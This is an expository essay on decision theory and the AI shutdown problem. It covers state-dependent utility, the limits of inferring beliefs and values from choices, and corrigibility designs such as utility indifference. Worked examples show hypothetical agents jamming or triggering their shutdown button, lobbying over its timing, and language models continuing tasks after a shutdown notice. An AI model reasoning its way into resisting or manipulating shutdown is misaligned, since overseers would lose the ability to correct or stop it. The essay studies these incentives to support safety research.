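# State-dependent utility and the limits of identifying corrigible agents from their behavior

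## Background: inferring beliefs and values from choices, and the shutdown problem

An agent has state-dependent utility when it values the same outcome differently depending on how the rest of the world turns out. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values combine into choices, usually assumes that utility is not state-dependent, because otherwise an observer who sees only an agent's choices may be unable to separate what the agent believes from what it values. A similar problem arises in AI safety. Some designs for AI systems that accept shutdown make the system value shutdown and continued operation equally, and anyone who wants to check such a system, or train one from examples, must rely mostly on behavior.

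Two grant-makers are deciding whether to fund a risky research project. The first thinks the project has a 1 in 10 chance of success and values success at 100 units. The second thinks it has a 1 in 2 chance and values success at 20. Neither sees any value in a failed project, so its expected value is 10 for both. Both will therefore choose the project over a safe grant worth 8, and a safe grant worth 12 over the project. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a forum post, describes a similar case in which two billionaires start funding AI alignment research. April now thinks the research is more likely to work (a 10% chance of saving 10 billion lives), while Autumn now cares more about the result (a 0.001% chance of something as good as saving 100 trillion lives). Both calculate an expected value of a billion lives, so their donations look the same even though April changed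 a belief and Autumn changed a moral view.

### Expected utility and representation theorems

A *state* is a way the world may turn out that settles what each available act leads to. An *act* is an option, described by the *outcome* it gives in each state. The agent's *probabilities* measure how likely it thinks each state is, and its *utilities* measure how much it values each outcome. For the first grant-maker the choice looks like this:

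| | Project would succeed (probability 0.1) | Project would fail (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the project | 100 | 0 |
| Make the safe grant | 8 | 8 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by each state's probability. In symbols, U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. Funding the project has expected utility 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 and the safe grant has 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8, so an agent that maximizes expected utility funds the project. The units are arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding 3 would not change any choice.

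A side bet can tell the two grant-makers apart if the prize is worth as much to each of them after a success as after a failure. Suppose that, once the project is under way, each can choose between a prize worth 10 units if it succeeds and a gift worth 3 units for certain. The bet is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the first and 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the second, so the first takes the gift and the second takes the bet. But the first grant-maker's utility may be state-dependent. Suppose both prize and gift are money, and the first grant-maker has five times as much use for money after a success, when there is follow-up work to pay for. The bet is then worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the first grant-maker and the gift is worth 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.2, so both grant-makers take the bet and their choices no longer distinguish them.

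These calculations go from beliefs and values to choices, and a *representation theorem* goes in the other direction. It states that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known such theorem for lotteries whose probabilities the agent already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to infer utilities from such choices with a person who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

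Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem goes further and derives the probabilities from preferences as well. For example, if an agent would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, it presumably thinks heads is more likely. Savage's axioms require, among other things, that the agent rank all acts consistently and that, when comparing two acts, it ignore any state in which both give the same outcome. Another axiom, State Neutrality, requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. The coin inference needs an assumption of this kind because an agent that enjoys prizes more after heads might bet on heads while thinking tails just as likely. Without assumptions that keep the value of outcomes the same across states, many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices.

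The usual way to protect State Neutrality is to describe outcomes more finely. If lemonade is better in hot weather, "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" become separate outcomes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. If the same repair were applied to a shutdown button, the agent would need preferences about obeying a press of the button in a state where nobody presses it.

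Philosophers also dispute what the theorems establish even when the axioms hold. The theorems show that an agent *can be described as* having certain probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems cannot characterize degrees of belief and utilities at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reply that the derived functions need not match the agent's real beliefs and desires, but that inference to the best explanation favors the interpretation that they do. That reply is more plausible for people, whom we have other reasons to think have beliefs, than for an AI system whose inner workings are in question.

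### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word "corrigible" for an AI system that goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally have reason to resist them. They study a small case, an agent with a shutdown button, and ask for a utility function with these properties:

- The agent shuts down when its operators press the button.
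- It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- Any subsystems or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) condenses these into the problem of designing a useful agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, leaves the button alone, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues chose the button because it is simple enough to model exactly, and nobody involved expects to attach a literal one to an advanced system.

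An ordinary goal-directed agent has a motive to resist shutdown because being shut down gets in the way of nearly any goal. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it finishes its work and 0 if it shuts down first. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, its operators will press the button with probability 0.4. If the agent jams the button, it gives up 1 unit of work but lowers that probability to 0.1, which raises its expected utility.

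- Leave the button alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Jam the button: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

The agent jams the button because the work then gets done more often, not because it fears death or has a drive to survive.

The obvious repair is to give the agent some utility for shutting down on command, but the amount matters. Set it at 20, and suppose the agent can also spend 1 unit of work to get the button pressed with probability 0.9. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, while causing a press is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues proved that, in their model, too low a reward for shutdown gives the agent reason to work to prevent it, and too high a reward gives it reason to work to cause it. If the reward is 10, the value of the uninterrupted work, leaving the button alone is worth 10, jamming it 9.1 and causing a press 9.9, so the agent does its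 work and ignores the button. Indifference therefore looked attractive, and the first serious proposal was *utility indifference*, a design that adds a compensating term to keep the utilities of shutting down and continuing equal as the agent's prospects change.

The shutdown problem therefore depends on how much the agent values one state, "button pressed", compared with another. It also fits poorly into Savage's framework, where the agent cannot control which state occurs, because here some of the agent's options change the state.

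Researchers disagree about how widely real systems would have a motive to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the standard argument moves too quickly from "survival would help with many goals" to "agents with a wide range of goals will seek survival". An agent may have several goals, and one may be respect for human preferences, which can count against staying on. In terms of the arithmetic above, Thorstad's point is that nobody has shown that the utility of shutdown is near 0 for the agents people will build. That seems right, so we have to find out what value a particular system places on shutdown.

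### Three ways of relying on behavior

One task is *verification*, which means checking whether an agent that is supposed to be indifferent to shutdown actually is. Someone puts the agent in a situation where it faces shutdown and watches what it does. Thorstad describes such a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who set thirteen language models to work on a list of math problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The hope is to infer what the model values from what it did.

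In *elicitation*, an investigator with no prior claim to check offers the agent choices designed to reveal its preferences and fits a utility function to the answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports doing this with seven language models, using outcomes related to religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) has models choose among actions with uncertain outcomes, and reports that preferences estimated from those choices describe later actions substantially better than the preferences the models state. Questions about shutdown need some extra care because an agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving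 one option always makes an indifferent agent prefer it, but may leave an agent with a gap still preferring neither, so a single tied choice does not distinguish the two.

The remaining task is *learning*. Developers collect demonstrations of the behavior they want and have an algorithm infer what the demonstrator was pursuing, instead of writing down a corrigible agent's utility function themselves. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning and the inferred quantity a reward function. (In that field "state" usually means the condition of the environment at a given moment, a different sense from the one used so far.) *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a large-scale application that estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved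 the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. For corrigibility, developers would hope that demonstrations of accepting shutdown in familiar settings yield a reward function that also leads an agent to accept it in unfamiliar ones.

### Identification

All three tasks depend on whether the relevant kind of behavior is enough to determine the answer. Econometricians call this the question of identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) defines a quantity as identified if unlimited data of a given type, together with the model's assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. This question comes before estimation, because if two values would produce exactly the same data, no estimation method can reliably find the right one.

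*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Experimenters often see even splits and attribute them to a preference for fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer, one who cares only about their own money and one who cares equally about both players' money, and pairs each with three possible beliefs about how likely responders are to accept. With $12 to divide, the best offers are as follows.

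| Proposer cares about | Acceptance chance rises from 1/2 at $0 to 1 at $6 | Rises from 0 at $0 to 1 at $6 | Rises from 0 at $0 to 1 at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Both players' money | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer $6. Watching ten thousand proposers instead of a hundred would give a better estimate of how many people offer $6, but it would not show how many of them are fair-minded and how many are selfish people who expect responders to reject anything less. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, makes the general point that larger samples sharpen the inferences a researcher can already make, but new kinds of inference need either new knowledge or a new kind of data. In the ultimatum game, the new data could be the proposers' own estimates of the chance of acceptance. These estimates help only to the extent that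 proposers report them faithfully. Manski largely assumes faithful reporting by survey respondents, but the assumption would need separate support for an AI system.

Learning from demonstrations has the same limit. In an environment with two conditions and two possible actions, a demonstrator's behavior provides only two facts, the frequency of the first action in each condition, while the reward function has four entries. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when two reward functions give the demonstrations the same distribution, no estimator that uses only the demonstrations can tell them apart, however many demonstrations it has. Algorithms still return a single reward function, but Rawat and Rust explain that different methods use different principles to choose among the candidates that fit, so the uniqueness comes from the algorithm. They also show that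 the choice matters because rewards that fit the old behavior equally well can predict different behavior once the environment changes. Choosing the simplest candidate is a common tie-breaker, though Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, reports knowing of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

Data can also narrow down a quantity without determining it exactly, as with the agent with the jammable button. With the costs and probabilities given earlier, the agent jams the button if shutdown on command is worth less than 7 to it, causes a press if shutdown is worth more than 10.2, and leaves the button alone in between. Seeing it leave the button alone, even a million times, shows only that the value lies between 7 and 10.2, whereas indifference requires 10. An experiment in which tampering costs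 0.1 instead of 1 would narrow the range to between 9.7 and 10.02.

Even inferring that range requires knowing what the agent believes. An agent might place no value on shutdown but wrongly believe that jamming the button would have no effect. It would compare 0.6 × 10 = 6 for leaving the button alone with 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for jamming it, and would always leave it alone.

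## Representation theorems: many pairs of probability and utility fit the same choices

Savage's theorem leaves this difficulty in place because it assumes that outcomes have the same value in every state, which choices cannot confirm. Without that assumption, even an observer who knew all of an agent's preferences among acts could attribute almost any probabilities to the agent.

### The derivation

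Suppose there are finitely many states. An agent has probabilities P(s), all positive for now, and a utility function U(s, z) that may give outcome z a different value in each state. It ranks every act f by the sum

Σ P(s) · U(s, f(s)).

Now pick any other positive probabilities Q(s) and any number b(s) for each state, and define a new utility function:

V(s, z) = P(s) · U(s, z) / Q(s) + b(s).

A second agent, with probabilities Q and utilities V, ranks acts by

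Σ Q(s) · V(s, f(s)) = Σ P(s) · U(s, f(s)) + Σ Q(s) · b(s).

Q(s) cancels out of the first sum on the right, which leaves the first agent's expected utility. The other sum does not contain f, so it adds the same number to every act. The two agents therefore rank all acts identically.

For example, suppose one agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.2 and values a dollar at 1 unit whether or not it rains. Another gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values a dollar at 0.4 units if it rains and 1.6 if it stays dry.

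| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| First agent's value for a dollar | 1 | 1 |
| Second agent's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second agent's value for a dollar | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Probability × value of a dollar (both agents) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each agent can choose either $10 if it rains or $3 if it stays dry. The first agent compares 0.2 × 10 = 2 with 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The second compares 0.5 × 4 = 2 with 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4. Both choose the $3 bet, and they would also choose alike between any other pair of bets, because only the bottom row of the table affects the totals.

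Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that an observer could use this freedom to attribute the same beliefs to everyone. If Q treats all states as equally likely and each agent's utilities are rescaled in each state to compensate, then the same probability distribution fits all agents who satisfy Savage's axioms, however differently they behave.

### Scale and level

Often an agent's utilities have the same shape in every state and differ only in two numbers:

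U(s, z) = k(s) · u(z) + b(s).

The positive number k(s) is the *scale* of the state, or how much a given improvement in outcome is worth there. The number b(s) is its *level*, or how good or bad the state is in itself. The expected utility of an act is then Σ P(s) · k(s) · u(f(s)), plus a constant. Probability and scale appear only as a product, so an agent that shows little interest in what it would receive in some state may think the state unlikely or may have little use for the prizes there.

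The level of utility in each state has no effect on choices between bets. A farmer who dreads rain and a farmer who wants it can place identical bets on the weather, because no bet changes whether it rains.

There is no further freedom beyond this, at least under some technical conditions. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, set out a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. It applies to money outcomes and at least three states that matter to the agent, and it requires continuous preferences that favor more money in each of those states. Write A(s, z) for the product P(s) · U(s, z). If some other set of functions B(s, z) represents the same preferences when summed across states, then

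B(s, z) = σ · A(s, z) + τ(s),

with a single positive number σ for all states and a separate constant τ(s) for each. Because σ is common to all states, choices do settle some ratios. Both agents in the table give a dollar in dry weather four times the weight of a dollar in rain, and any other pair of probabilities and utilities that fits their choices has to reproduce that ratio. Wakker and Zank conclude that only the products are meaningful.

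Choices also reveal a good deal about how the agent values outcomes within a state. Every pair that fits them gives the same ranking of outcomes, the same ranking of differences between outcomes, and the same aversion to risk. Baccelli describes an asymmetry in which choices essentially identify the agent's desires but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified. This holds only for desires about what happens within a state, because comparisons between states depend on the scale and level of utility in each, which choices leave open.

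### How Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann, obtain a unique probability

In Savage's theory, as in the coin example, an agent who prefers to stake a prize on state s rather than on state t considers s more probable. Suppose winning the prize instead of nothing raises u by d. Then a bet on s adds P(s) · k(s) · d to the agent's expected utility, and a bet on t adds P(t) · k(t) · d. The preference therefore shows that P(s) · k(s) is greater than P(t) · k(t), but it shows that P(s) is greater than P(t) only if the scales k(s) and k(t) are equal.

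Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached a unique probability by a shorter route in 1963. In their framework the outcome in each state can itself be a lottery with known odds, such as a coin toss for $100. The agent's preferences among these lotteries give it a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function in each state. Anscombe and Aumann assume that it ranks the lotteries the same way in every state that matters to it, and it follows that

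P(s) · U(s, z) = w(s) · u(z) + c(s),

where u is the same function throughout and the weights w(s) are positive. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1, and the theorem then treats them as the agent's probabilities. But w(s) is the product P(s) · k(s) again. Only someone who assumes that all the scales are equal can read it as a probability.

Savage's uniqueness result is correct, but it applies only to utility functions that are the same in every state. Under that restriction, only one probability distribution fits the agent's choices. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes this point about constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage's result assumes that these acts also give the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this, so the assumption has no behavioral content.

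Stronger axioms on preferences among acts cannot distinguish between the agents in the weather table, because those agents have exactly the same preferences among acts and so satisfy the same axioms.

### Dollars and yen

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane give an example in which the probabilities an observer infers depend on which outcome the observer treats as constant. Suppose the three states are exchange rates at which a dollar buys 100, 125 or 150 yen. The agent is indifferent between receiving $1 only in the first state, only in the second or only in the third. Since it can change money at the going rate, it is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third. Its utility is proportional to the amount of money in either currency.

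An observer who offers bets in dollars and assumes that a dollar has constant value will conclude that the three states are equally likely. An observer who offers bets in yen and makes the same assumption about yen will look for probabilities that satisfy

100 · P₁ = 125 · P₂ = 150 · P₃,

and the only ones that add up to 1 are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

| | 100 yen to the dollar | 125 yen | 150 yen |
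|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if dollars have constant value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability if yen have constant value | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

Both observers have applied the theory correctly. The agent's bets in each currency satisfy the axioms, and each observer derives a probability distribution that is unique given the assumption.

An observer who saw bets in both currencies would also learn that the two cannot both have constant value, because the agent prefers 110 yen to $1 in the first state and $1 to 110 yen in the third. But the choices do not show which currency has constant value, if either does. An agent who spends everything in Chicago may well value a dollar equally in all three states, and one who spends everything in Tokyo may value a yen equally in all three. If the Chicago agent holds the probabilities in the upper row and the Tokyo agent holds those in the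 lower row, they will make the same choices.

An observer who offers baskets of goods instead of currency must still assume that the baskets are worth the same in every state. A basket of food, for example, is worth less to someone who has lost their appetite.

### The man whose wife is ill

Aumann, whose own theorem relied on constant outcomes, raised the difficulty in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, printed in 1987 in a collection of essays by the economist Jacques Drèze. The letter concerns a man whose wife is gravely ill. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops the case in detail. Mrs. Smith faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she may base her decision on his opinion. To find out what he really thinks, she has a decision theorist offer him bets on the result.

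Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of surviving her operation. He values $x at x units if she lives, but only x/2 if she dies, because he would then enjoy everything half as much. A prize of $100 if she survives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same prize if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He therefore bets exactly like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks her chance of survival is 2/3. Savage's method would therefore put his probability at 2/3, and Mrs. Smith would be too confident about the operation if she relied on that figure.

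Paying Mr. Smith for an accurate forecast would not help. Forecasters are often paid under a *scoring rule*, which bases the payment on the probability they report and what then happens. Suppose Mr. Smith reports a probability r of survival and receives, in hundreds of dollars, 1 − (1 − r)² if she lives and 1 − r² if she dies. Someone who values money equally in both states does best by reporting their true probability. But reporting 1/2 is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5625 to Mr. Smith, while reporting 2/3 is worth 0.5 × 0.889 + 0.25 × 0.556 = 0.583, so he reports 2/3. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas 2021) explains that a scoring rule is a menu of acts, so a forecast is a single choice from that menu.

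We can learn even less from Mr. Smith's bets about how much he wants his wife to live. If we subtract 1,000 units from the utility of every outcome in which she dies, the expected utility of every bet falls by 500, so he makes the same bets. He also makes the same bets if we instead add 1,000 units, so that he hopes she dies.

Savage replied by redescribing the outcomes, so that "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed" count as different outcomes. As with the lemonade, the theorem then requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that gives Mr. Smith $50 and a successful operation in the state where the operation fails. Nobody can offer him that act, so the derived probability depends partly on preferences that no choice could reveal. Baccelli also objects that redescribing outcomes this way removes every conceivable case of state-dependent utility.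 Savage's axioms about state-dependence would then be true by definition, although he presented them as conditions that an agent's preferences might violate.

Tsakas (2022) reports in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that Savage admitted to Aumann that the difficulty was serious, but was "willing to live with it" because he saw no better alternative.

### What choices can test

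Some kinds of state-dependent utility do show up in behavior. In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr. Smith would become more cautious after his wife's death, so $x would be worth √x units to him if she dies and x units if she survives. He again gives her a 1/2 chance. He can stake a prize either on her death, which has probability 0.5, or on both her survival and an unrelated one-in-five draw coming up, which has probability 0.1. For a $100 prize, he compares 0.5 × 10 = 5 with 0.1 × 100 = 10 and backs survival with the draw. For a $9 prize, he compares 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and backs her death. The event he appears to think more likely changes with the size of the prize, which violates one of Savage's axioms.

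A different Mr. Smith would give up worldly things if his wife died and would then prefer less money to more, so he would refuse a free bet that paid out if she died. If we inferred his beliefs from his bets, we would conclude that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event. His preferences also violate the axioms, because he prefers more money if she lives and less if she dies. The husband who would only enjoy everything half as much after her death satisfies the axioms.

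Tsakas divides the claim that an agent has state-independent preferences into two. The first is that its choices can be represented by some probabilities and a utility function that is the same in every state. Choices can test this claim, and the cautious husband's choices fail the test. The second is that these probabilities and this utility function are the agent's *actual* ones, which choices among acts cannot test because the rival pairs fit them equally well. So an agent may pass every consistency check in Savage's theory while an observer still has its probabilities wrong.

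Watching the agent change its bets as evidence comes in does not help. Suppose a scan gives a good result with probability 0.8 if the operation will succeed and 0.2 if it will fail. After a good result, the husband who began at 1/2 moves to 0.8 by Bayes' rule. With his scales of 1 and 1/2, he now weights money in the two states in the ratio 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 0.5, or 8 to 1. A man who began at 2/3 and values money equally in both states moves to 8/9, so his ratio is also 8 to 1. The good result multiplies both men's ratios by 4, so two agents who bet alike before the evidence will bet alike afterwards. Wakker and Zank credit this result to Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind.

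Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* adds another family of rival representations, in which the agent's probabilities and utilities depend on the act it chooses. Suppose a superstitious fan gives her team a 1/2 chance of winning but thinks that betting on it would cut the chance to 1/4, and she gets twice the usual pleasure from money won that way. A bet that pays $10 if the team wins is worth 1/4 × 20 = 5 to her. It is worth the same, 1/2 × 10 = 5, to an ordinary fan who gives the team a 1/2 chance whatever anyone bets. The lower probability and the higher utility cancel, so her bets on the team do not reveal that she believes her own actions affect the result.

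### Null states

A state s is *null* for an agent if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in that state. In the formula for expected utility, this means that P(s) · U(s, z) is the same for every outcome z. This happens if P(s) is zero, meaning the agent thinks the state is impossible, or if U(s, z) does not vary with z, meaning nothing that could happen in that state makes any difference to the agent. Baccelli calls the first kind of state "cognitively null" and the second "conatively null".

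Baccelli describes an expert on the politics of a remote country who is convinced that a certain candidate will win the election, and who regards this as such a disaster that money would be worth nothing to her afterwards. Suppose she gives the candidate a 0.9 chance of winning. A bet that pays a million dollars if the candidate wins is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 to her, so she would pay nothing for it. A colleague who is certain that the candidate will lose also values the bet at nothing. Savage's theorem assigns both of them a probability of zero for a win, although the expert's actual probability is 0.9.

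Null states also loosen the condition on Q in the derivation above. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane described the rival probabilities as constrained only by which states have probability zero. Baccelli shows that the constraint is weaker, because an observer can give a null state any probability below 1 as long as they also assign the same utility to every outcome in that state. An observer can therefore infer from choices only that the agent gives a non-null state some positive probability, which might be 0.999 or 0.001, and that it does not regard a null state as certain (assuming that it prefers some outcome to another in at least one state). So an agent that ignores what would follow a press of its shutdown button may be indifferent to those outcomes or sure that nobody will press the button.

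### Whether the split is a convention

Decision theorists disagree about how much this matters. Tsakas reports an early view that it is not really a problem, because state-independent utility is a normalization, like choosing the zero on a thermometer. On this view, the resulting probabilities may differ from the agent's actual beliefs, but the theorist loses nothing by picking the convenient pair, since every rival pair predicts the same choices among acts. Wakker and Zank go further with a version of Savage's theory that uses only the products of probability and utility and contains no probabilities.

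Philosophers have a related dispute about whether the rival pairs describe different facts about an agent. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses Lyle Zynda's point that preferences which fit expected utility also fit a different rule applied to degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Anyone who thinks that degrees of belief are real features of an agent then has to explain whether the two representations are different psychological models or two notations for the same one. If they are two notations, there is no fact about which is correct for an observer to discover.

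Tsakas and Baccelli both assume that there is an actual belief to find. This fits the majority view among philosophers, who according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy understand a preference as a judgment that explains choices, not as the choices themselves. Tsakas argues mainly on practical grounds that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's bets. An investor asks a property expert about future house prices to decide what to buy, not to learn whether the expert will buy a house. A researcher who asks Democrats and Republicans who will win an election may want to know whether their beliefs have diverged or whether both sides just like betting on their own candidate. Mrs. Smith is in the investor's position, and the difference between 1/2 and 2/3 might decide whether she has the operation.

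The convention view is right about choices among acts only when the agent has no influence over the state. Suppose Mr. Smith can pay for a better surgeon and so improve his wife's chances. How much he will pay depends on how much better he thinks it is for her to live, a level that had no effect on any of his bets. Two husbands who had always bet alike could therefore make very different offers, and a theorist who had picked a representation for convenience would have no basis for predicting either one. The same problem arises when an agent can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed.

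The two sides agree on the mathematics even for choices where the agent has no such influence. In a survey of the field, Dreze and Rustichini state that observable choices in "games against nature" do not identify an agent's probabilities, and they suggest supplementing those choices with hypothetical preferences.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's framework

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids Savage's impossible acts by not separating states, acts and outcomes. The agent has preferences among propositions, such as "the operation succeeds" or "Mr. Smith bets on success". Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability D(A), which is the average desirability of the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's representation theorem. The central condition on preferences is that they average (Bolker 1998, in *The Logic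 of Decision*). If A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" between the two.

This framework has a non-uniqueness of its own. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, and choose a number c small enough that 1 + c · D(A) is positive for every A. Then define

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · D(A)) and D′(A) = D(A) / (1 + c · D(A)).

The product P′(A) · D′(A) equals P(A) · D(A), so D′ is still a probability-weighted average, with weights from P′. The new probabilities add up to 1 because the products P(A) · D(A) add up to 0 across any complete set of alternatives. D′ rises whenever D rises, so the agent's preferences are unchanged.

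For instance, suppose an agent thinks good news and bad news equally likely and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. With c = 0.5, good news gets a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 0.67, and bad news gets a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. An agent with these new values is more optimistic and would take bad news harder, but it has the same preferences. Two agents with the same preferences can even disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. According to a footnote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this follows from the non-uniqueness because, in Jeffrey and Bolker's infinite domain, two probability functions that order all propositions the same way must be identical.

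The freedom is much smaller than in Savage's framework with state-dependent utility, where an observer can choose the probability of every non-null state separately. Here only the number c can vary, and equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities whatever its value. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique. This freedom is smaller because the framework starts from more information, including whether Mr. Smith would rather his wife lived or died. He can express that preference in a choice only if he has some influence over the operation.

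## Formal models: agents built to value both button states equally

An agent's designers, unlike its observers, can write its utility function. Several proposals for the shutdown problem use this ability to set how much the agent values the state in which someone presses the button. Bets about the button would not reveal that value, but the value determines whether an agent that can tamper with the button will do so.

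### The plain compound utility

Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps: the agent acts, the operators press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The agent's designers have a normal utility function U_N, which describes the work they want done, and a shutdown utility function U_S, which scores shutting down high and anything else low. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does.

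This agent shuts down after a press. It would still do so if the designers doubled U_S or added 100 to it, because shutting down would still score higher than the alternatives. But these changes affect what the agent does earlier, while it can still influence the button. For example, the agent with the jammable button faces a 0.4 chance of a press and can give up 1 unit of work to change that chance to 0.1 or 0.9. If c is the utility of shutting down, the agent jams the button when c is below 7 and raises the chance of a press to 0.9 when c is above 10.2.

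Setting c at 10 removes both motives, but only while the work is worth 10. If its value rises to 30, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 and jamming it is worth 0.9 × 29 + 0.1 × 10 = 27.1. If the work's value falls to 4, leaving the button alone is worth 6.4 and causing a press is worth 9.3.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same sensitivity in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. It can also give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 or less the agent lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 or more it lobbied for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby. So anyone inspecting an agent with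 a plain compound utility would have to confirm that c matches the value of the agent's remaining work, and check again whenever that value changed.

### Armstrong's compensating term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed building the adjustment into the utility function. In the original scenario, explosives are attached to an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. If the AI values its destruction as highly as carrying on, it gains nothing by disarming the explosives, so it will probably leave them in place even if it plans to turn against people. The designers can do this without knowing what the AI values. They only need to shift its utilities in worlds where the explosives go off, so that the average there matches the average in worlds where the explosives don't go off.

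In the button model, this means adding a term f(a) to U_S for each first action a, chosen so that

E[U_N | not pressed, a] = E[U_S | pressed, a] + f(a).

Rearranging gives

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

Both expectations assume that the agent does as well as it can, so the term is the best expected value under the normal goal minus the best under the shutdown goal. The term does not depend on what the agent does after a press, so the agent still shuts down.

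Suppose U_S gives 5 for shutting down. The three options now look like this:

| First action | Chance of a press | Value if not pressed | Compensation | Value if pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.4 | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Jam it | 0.1 | 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Cause a press | 0.9 | 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 | 9 |

The chance of a press no longer affects the calculation. If the agent's prospects rise to 30, the expected utilities become 30, 29 and 29, and if tampering lowers utility by only 0.01, leaving the button alone is still better by that amount. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent always prefers whichever first action has the higher value of E[U_N | not pressed, a], so before any press it behaves as if it were certain the button would not be pressed.

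The compensation f(a) depends on the agent's first action, so it does more than add a constant to the utility of the pressed state. It cancels the action's effect on expected utility under the shutdown goal and replaces it with the action's effect on expected utility under the normal goal.

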